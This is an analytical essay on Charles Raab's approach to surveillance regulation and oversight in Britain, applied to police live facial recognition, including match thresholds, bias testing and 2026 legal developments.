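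One of their examples was the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, under which many public bodies could authorise their own surveillance without going to a judge. They cited the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which counted 372 local authorities that had used the Act for more than 8,500 operations in two years. Councils had used it to investigate dog fouling, fly-tipping and suspected abuse of sick leave by their own staff. Few of these operations seem likely to have passed an independent test of necessity, and self-authorisation did not require one.

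The first of the four recommendations was a clear set of privacy principles to guide legislators, regulators and government departments. Britain already had eight data protection principles, which included requirements that organisations process data fairly, keep it accurate and hold no more than they needed. Raab and Goold wanted to restate these within the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention, and to emphasise lawfulness, accountability, transparency and an effective remedy. They also wanted to rethink consent, which organisations often treated as impossible or optional.

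Raab and Goold cited the data protection specialist Chris Pounder's criticism of the existing principles, which was that the law dealt mostly with *how* to process data and too little with *whether* to do so. Pounder proposed nine more principles, most of which would make the state demonstrate that a new surveillance measure was necessary and proportionate, or would improve the scrutiny of such measures by Parliament and regulators. Raab and Goold called such principles central to protecting Article 8 rights. Raab put a similar question to the Committee three years later. In both cases, the state would have to justify a measure before anyone discussed how to run it.

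Their second recommendation was to reform existing legislation to fit the principles, and to let courts enforce data protection rules directly. The third was more coherent regulation. Parliament could reallocate the commissioners' powers, merge their offices or make them work more closely together. It should also give every government database of personal information a basis in statute, with defined limits and a remedy for individuals. The fourth concerned technology and organisations. The government should require contractors to build privacy into their products, pay for public education and set up a taskforce to spread good practice between departments. Raab and Goold also wanted IT professionals' training to cover privacy.

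Much of the proposal leaves the details for other bodies to work out. A forum of lawyers and academics would write the principles, a legal body would investigate how to strengthen the right, and a group of experts would design options for the regulators. Raab and Goold argue that a long list of detailed amendments would be premature, and that piecemeal reform had caused the problem. That is reasonable, but it left the hardest work undone. They also acknowledge that broad principles do not remove problems of interpretation and enforcement. A chief constable who accepted that surveillance must be proportionate would still have to decide how many cameras to put in Alum Rock.

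### Surveillance impact assessment

In 2012, David Wright and Raab proposed the surveillance impact assessment, a structured study of a surveillance system's effects on individuals, groups and society. The study is meant to take place before anyone uses the system, while there is still time to change the plan. It builds on the privacy impact assessment, which organisations such as the US Department of Homeland Security already carried out on new information systems.

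Raab looks beyond individual privacy because surveillance can harm people without revealing anything about them in particular. Bennett and Raab note that organisations increasingly make decisions about people based on inferences about the groups they supposedly belong to. If a computer marks everyone in a postcode as a poor credit risk, a resident may be refused a loan even though nobody has looked closely at her finances. An assessment limited to whether the lender had stored her data securely would miss this problem.

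Bennett and Raab trace some of this thinking to the sociologist Gary Marx, who in 1998 suggested twenty-nine questions to ask about any form of surveillance. Existing data protection law covered roughly half of them. The rest concerned matters neglected in the law, such as physical or psychological harm and whether the goal was appropriate.

Birmingham shows what an early assessment might have changed, though Wright and Raab did not write about it for this purpose. Before signing contracts, the police would have had to describe the scheme honestly, list the people it affected, ask residents what they thought and consider less intrusive ways of following suspects. An assessment could still have become a formality, particularly if the force had written it alone and no outside body had the power to send it back.

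The General Data Protection Regulation calls for an "objective assessment" of risk, but Bennett and Raab doubt that anyone can put such an assessment beyond dispute. They add that people's perceptions of harm are also social facts, which politicians and regulators may have to heed more than experts' estimates. The assessment therefore cannot avoid the difficulty about objective and subjective security that Raab left open in his evidence, but it can at least record the disagreement.

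Timothy Mitchener-Nissen, a researcher on surveillance technology, objects that assessing one technology at a time misses the cumulative effect. A town might approve number-plate cameras one year, drones the next and software to link their records the year after. Each addition could pass assessment because it would reduce privacy only slightly and was expected to improve security. Residents would end up under constant observation even though no one had decided that they should be.

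This is a serious objection, and it applies to proportionality as well, since courts also tend to see one measure at a time. An assessor could answer part of it by asking what a drone adds to the cameras already below it, and by treating the latest addition as the most harmful when residents have almost no unobserved space left. Raab's work with Bennett on the distribution of risks suggests a similar approach, because it starts with the people exposed to surveillance and looks across the sectors that hold their data. But a police force that wants a drone has little reason to study everybody else's cameras and may not know about the secret ones, so someone with a wider view would have to track the total amount of surveillance.

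### Raab's borrowings from Washington

Some of the institutions Raab recommended to the Intelligence and Security Committee could do that job, although he did not suggest them for this reason. He took them from President Obama's Review Group. He accepted that Britain could not copy American structures directly, but thought they might inspire additions to its "slender" oversight machinery.

The Review Group wanted a privacy and civil liberties official with a place in both the National Security Staff and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending. The official would work on policy, separately from the people who check compliance, and would be a contact for outside experts, campaigners and companies. Raab liked the idea of involving such an official while a government was still making security policy. He wrote that the role would provide "a counterweight"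 to interests that undervalue privacy, which suggests that he also finds the balancing metaphor hard to avoid.

The group also proposed a Civil Liberties and Privacy Protection Board. The existing American board covered only counter-terrorism and had taken its final form in 2012, after eight years of argument in Washington about its independence. The new board would also oversee foreign intelligence, and agency employees could bring it privacy complaints. An Office of Technology Assessment inside the board would examine the agencies' technical plans and support technologies that protect privacy. Raab thought this last idea might suit Britain best, because ministers, members of Parliament and commissioners struggled to keep up with the technology they were supposed to supervise.

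A new board may still rely on the idea of balancing. In the 2007 law that reconstituted the American board, Congress quoted the 9/11 Commission's view that the choice between security and liberty is a "false choice", but then told the board to ensure that the government "balanced" action against terrorism with privacy and civil liberties.

### What happened in Britain

The Committee did not adopt Raab's question. Raab points out that in its 2015 report, the Committee did not explain what it meant by security, consider whether privacy might matter to anyone besides the individual, or examine how to achieve a balance. Anderson and the Independent Surveillance Review both reported later that year and were much closer to Raab on the social value of privacy.

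Parliament legislated for a British Privacy and Civil Liberties Board in section 46 of the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015. The name resembles that of the American board, but the government left out the word "oversight". Many people were sceptical, including Anderson, whose post the board was originally meant to replace. Raab called the section "general and opaque", and thought the bare outline of the board's functions belied its name. Ministers needed secondary legislation to create the board, and in 2017 he saw "no certainty" that they would ever do so.

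The larger reform was the Investigatory Powers Act, which became law in November 2016 and drew heavily on Anderson's report. Anderson had wanted a single commission to oversee surveillance, with access to technical and academic expertise, and the Independent Surveillance Review had proposed replacing three commissioners with one office. The Act created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner and a Technology Advisory Panel. These partly met Raab and Goold's 2011 call for coherence and Raab's call for overseers to have technical advice, though Anderson and the Review had pressed for both more recently and were much closer to the government.

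## How Raab's approach applies to AI-enabled surveillance

### What Raab has said about data science and AI

In his 2017 lecture to informatics students, Raab described data science as partly a product of surveillance. Much of the data that data scientists use is personal, and organisations gather much of that personal data by watching people. He also discussed profiling, which means analysing data about people to sort them into groups and predict what they will do. He thought it could help or harm both individuals and society. The problems he listed were false positives (flagging the wrong person), false negatives (missing the right one) and "social sorting" (treating people better or worse because of the category an organisation has put them in).

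That year he also helped to advise West Midlands Police, the force behind Project Champion. *Ethics Advisory Report for West Midlands Police* (Raab, Cave and colleagues, 2017) examined the National Analytics Solution, a plan by several law enforcement bodies to use advanced analytics to prevent harm and reduce crime. The force welcomed the advice, replied with comments and began work on the project.

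Hijmans and Raab (2021), in *Ethical Dimensions of the GDPR, AI Regulation, and Beyond*, discuss AI at more length. They accept that data protection law requires regulators to balance interests, but call the term ambiguous and say that any balancing must count what privacy does for society. For example, people who don't trust a public body to protect their data may give false information to their doctors, which makes public services and official statistics worse for everyone. Surveillance may also affect some groups more than others, either because they are targeted or because of where the equipment happens to be. If an algorithm classifies a person wrongly, the burden of proving the mistake "may be extremely high".

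The article also covers the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. The draft prohibited some police uses of real-time biometric identification but allowed the authorities to authorise exceptions. Hijmans and Raab complained that the draft's ethical principles appeared mostly in the preamble, while regulators would enforce its articles. Neither the article nor the lecture examines British police cameras, so what follows applies Raab's ideas and is not his own view.

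### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police watchlist. It expresses each face as numerical values and compares them with the values for people on the list, according to *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a bulletin from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers. Two pictures of the same person rarely match exactly, because the light and the angle differ, so the software measures how similar they are.

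The police choose a match threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how similar two faces must be before the software alerts an officer. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed suspects. According to *Policing Facial Recognition* (Gikay, 2025), the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses 0.64. After an alert, an officer decides whether to stop the person.

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other 99,990. The police get 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so slightly more than half of the alerts are false despite the low rate of wrong flags.

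This happens because so few people in the crowd are on the list. If 100 of them were, the same software would produce 90 correct alerts and still only about 10 false ones. The van's location can therefore affect the reliability of an alert as much as the quality of the software does.

These figures partly answer Raab's question about effectiveness, because they show how well the software finds faces but not whether crime fell. They don't show whether the scanning was necessary, because officers might have found the same nine people by knocking on their doors. Proportionality depends on what the nine had done, since a camera that finds nine suspected rapists is easier to justify than one that finds nine people with unpaid fines. The figures also don't identify the ten people wrongly flagged, who might all belong to one ethnic group. The police scanned another 99,981 people who produced no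 alert, so they don't affect the ratio of right to wrong alerts.

### The test for ethnic bias

The best-known British evidence on who gets wrongly flagged is a 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory, which the Metropolitan Police commissioned. The laboratory placed 400 volunteers in an estimated crowd of 130,000. Gikay, a law lecturer who favours the technology, gives these counts of false matches:

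| Match threshold | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The laboratory found the disparity statistically insignificant at 0.60 and 0.62, and recommended 0.64.

Pete Fussey, an academic expert on police facial recognition, objects that the sample was too small to support a claim of no bias. He and Daragh Murray argue that the test found no bias at 0.64 because it produced no false matches at that level, leaving nothing to compare. In a simplified example, 400 people each walk past a camera once, and the software wrongly flags, on average, one in 1,000 people from one half of the group and one in 10,000 from the other half. Despite this tenfold bias, the test would record no false alerts about four times out of five.

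Gikay replies that errors fell steadily as the threshold rose, which suggests that the threshold controls them. He adds that nobody can reasonably demand the complete removal of bias. He is right that a higher threshold protects people of every group. But in his figures, the gap between groups narrowed because there were fewer errors, not because the remaining errors were more evenly shared. At 0.58 and 0.60, the test recorded false matches for Black people and none for white people. The test supports the claim that 0.64 is a much better setting than 0.56, but it doesn't show that the software treats everyone equally at 0.64.

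Results from street use are also encouraging but incomplete. Gikay reports that the Metropolitan Police misidentified only eight people between January and August 2025 and arrested none of them, but nobody had studied their ethnicity.

A false alert can do harm without an arrest, as it did to Shaun Thompson, a community worker. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* describes how the software mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him in central London and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. Although the police say that a human makes the final decision, the officers left it to Thompson to prove who he was. His experience fits Hijmans and Raab's worry about the burden of proof.

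### The police case and the objections

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, or almost one a day. Some of the suspects were wanted for rape or kidnap. The paper also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent.

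The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, and critics who say the technology doesn't work have to explain them. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the announcement includes no comparison with a similar area without cameras and no information on whether offenders moved elsewhere. Raab would also want to know how many of the 173 the police could have found by other means.

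The figures for the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival of Caribbean culture, are harder to interpret. Police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their legal conditions. A table of error rates would count all 86 as correct matches. Whether the other 79 stops succeeded depends on their purpose. If the police wanted to catch people breaking their conditions, about 92 per cent of the stops failed, but if they wanted to remind offenders that officers were watching, every stop may have helped.

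Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, also supports the technology. In *From ambivalence to assurance*, he asks why politicians trust supermarkets to use it to catch shoplifters more than they trust the chief constable to use it to catch murderers. One answer is that a supermarket can't hold anyone in a cell, and its customers can shop elsewhere. But the comparison is also a good reason to regulate how supermarkets use the technology.

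Rights groups object to more than the errors. Big Brother Watch's *Rights and equalities groups condemn Police Scotland's decision* (2025) reports that fourteen organisations jointly called on Police Scotland to abandon its plans. They gave various reasons, including discrimination, a lack of evidence that the technology was necessary, and the absence of a democratic mandate. Amnesty's Scottish director called the technology "a tool of mass surveillance", and would presumably say the same of a system that made no errors.

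Some opponents also fear that people will stay away from places where the police scan faces. Murray suggested that this might happen at the 2025 Carnival. Gikay calls this implausible because about two million people came, but accepts that the concern is real at political protests. We can't tell from the attendance who stayed at home, but such a large crowd makes a dramatic effect unlikely. Raab's argument about the public value of privacy is also much stronger for a protest march than for a shopping street in Croydon, because a marcher may have good reason to fear the government that runs the cameras.

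The two sides also disagree about consent. Gikay argues that "policing by consent" requires general public support, not permission from each passer-by, and that ordinary street cameras could not operate on any other basis. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands individual consent, but it doesn't settle how far public support can justify surveillance. Hijmans and Raab write that protection from surveillance should not depend on majority opinion about safety.

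### The law in late 2026

England and Wales have no Act of Parliament specifically about police facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Metropolitan Police's revised policy of September 2024 and lost in April 2026. Local Government Lawyer reports that the High Court found the policy compatible with the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly, and rejected the argument that it gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

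Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the claimants asked the narrow question of whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. In Raab's terms, the judgment deals mainly with legality. A clear policy can still allow a pointless deployment, so a force that relies on the ruling still has to show that using a particular van in a particular street is worthwhile.

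In November 2026 the government promised a law that would let police use facial recognition only when intelligence suggests that wanted people could be in the area, and only proportionately. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The government also promised independent testing for bias, a statutory code for the police and a separate code for businesses. It had paid to triple the number of facial recognition vans before it promised the law.

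William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan but listed several gaps in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asked how necessity and proportionality will be measured, who will judge whether each use works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. Raab put similar questions to the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2014. The promised Police Reform Bill was not yet before Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November.

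Scotland, which has its own police force, has moved more slowly. In 2020 a parliamentary committee found "no justifiable basis" for investing in the technology. In 2023 an independent group on emerging police technology recommended that the business case for any new system include an ethical and human rights assessment, according to the Scottish Institute for Policing Research's *Police use of emerging technology*. That assessment resembles the surveillance impact assessment Wright and Raab had proposed.

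The governing Scottish National Party voted in 2025 to oppose police use of live facial recognition, but Plastow says the new justice secretary has since retreated from that position. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that ministers want to be sure of the law before any deployment. In October 2026, the chief constable, Jo Farrell, had the technology under "active consideration" for football disorder, according to O'Sullivan's *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* (2026).

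Officials still talk about balance. The ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) mentions proportionate use of biometric data and public confidence, then raises the question of "how we balance this" with ensuring that the police can use the technology. This sets rights against the use of a tool rather than against security, as if using the tool were valuable in itself, and so leaves out whether the tool makes anyone safer. The Home Office's *Options assessment* is clearer because it compares interference with rights to "the seriousness of harm" that the technologies are meant to prevent.

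The November 2026 announcement uses the word "proportionate" rather than "balance". But the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called the tools "vital to our safety" and said clear laws would give the public confidence in them. Like Hammond's speech, her comments present security as something people need and the safeguards as a way to reassure them.

### What AI changes in Raab's argument

AI makes Raab's point about groups more important. Wright and Raab (2014) argued in *Privacy principles, risks and harms* that principles designed for individuals and their data do not adequately protect groups or society. A false match rate that differs by ethnicity harms groups in this way, and a person who is wrongly stopped cannot detect it from their own case. Even perfect software would not remove the problem. If the police park a facial recognition van in the same district every Saturday, its residents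 will have their faces scanned far more often than people elsewhere, much as in Alum Rock.

The cumulative use of surveillance is another reason to take Raab's approach seriously. Webster expects facial recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones. International Business Times UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the Home Office is also considering it for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. Older forms of surveillance usually grew by adding equipment that residents could see. With AI, a council can upgrade an existing camera, and people who accepted it as a way of recording street fights may never learn that it can now recognise them.

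Raab's demand for technically competent overseers is also easier to defend now than in 2014. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.60 produced four false matches of Black people instead of none, though such a change could look like routine maintenance. Overseers have to know that the setting exists before they can ask who chose it, and they need some statistics to judge between Gikay and Fussey.

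Measurable errors do weaken one of Raab's objections to balancing, that privacy and security have no common metric. Suppose that raising the threshold in the invented case cut the false alerts from 10 to 1 and the correct ones from 9 to 7. The police would spare nine people a wrongful stop and miss two more people on the watchlist. People could disagree about whether that was a good trade-off, and would want to know what the two missed people had done, but they would at least be arguing about the same numbers. Officials could publish the figures, explain their choice and let others challenge it, which would meet several of Raab's complaints about balancing.

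This works because wrongful stops and missed suspects are both countable errors. Everyone else's loss of privacy is not an error, and it doesn't depend on the threshold, because the camera scans all 100,000 faces regardless. A police force could choose the best possible threshold and still have no good reason to put the camera there.
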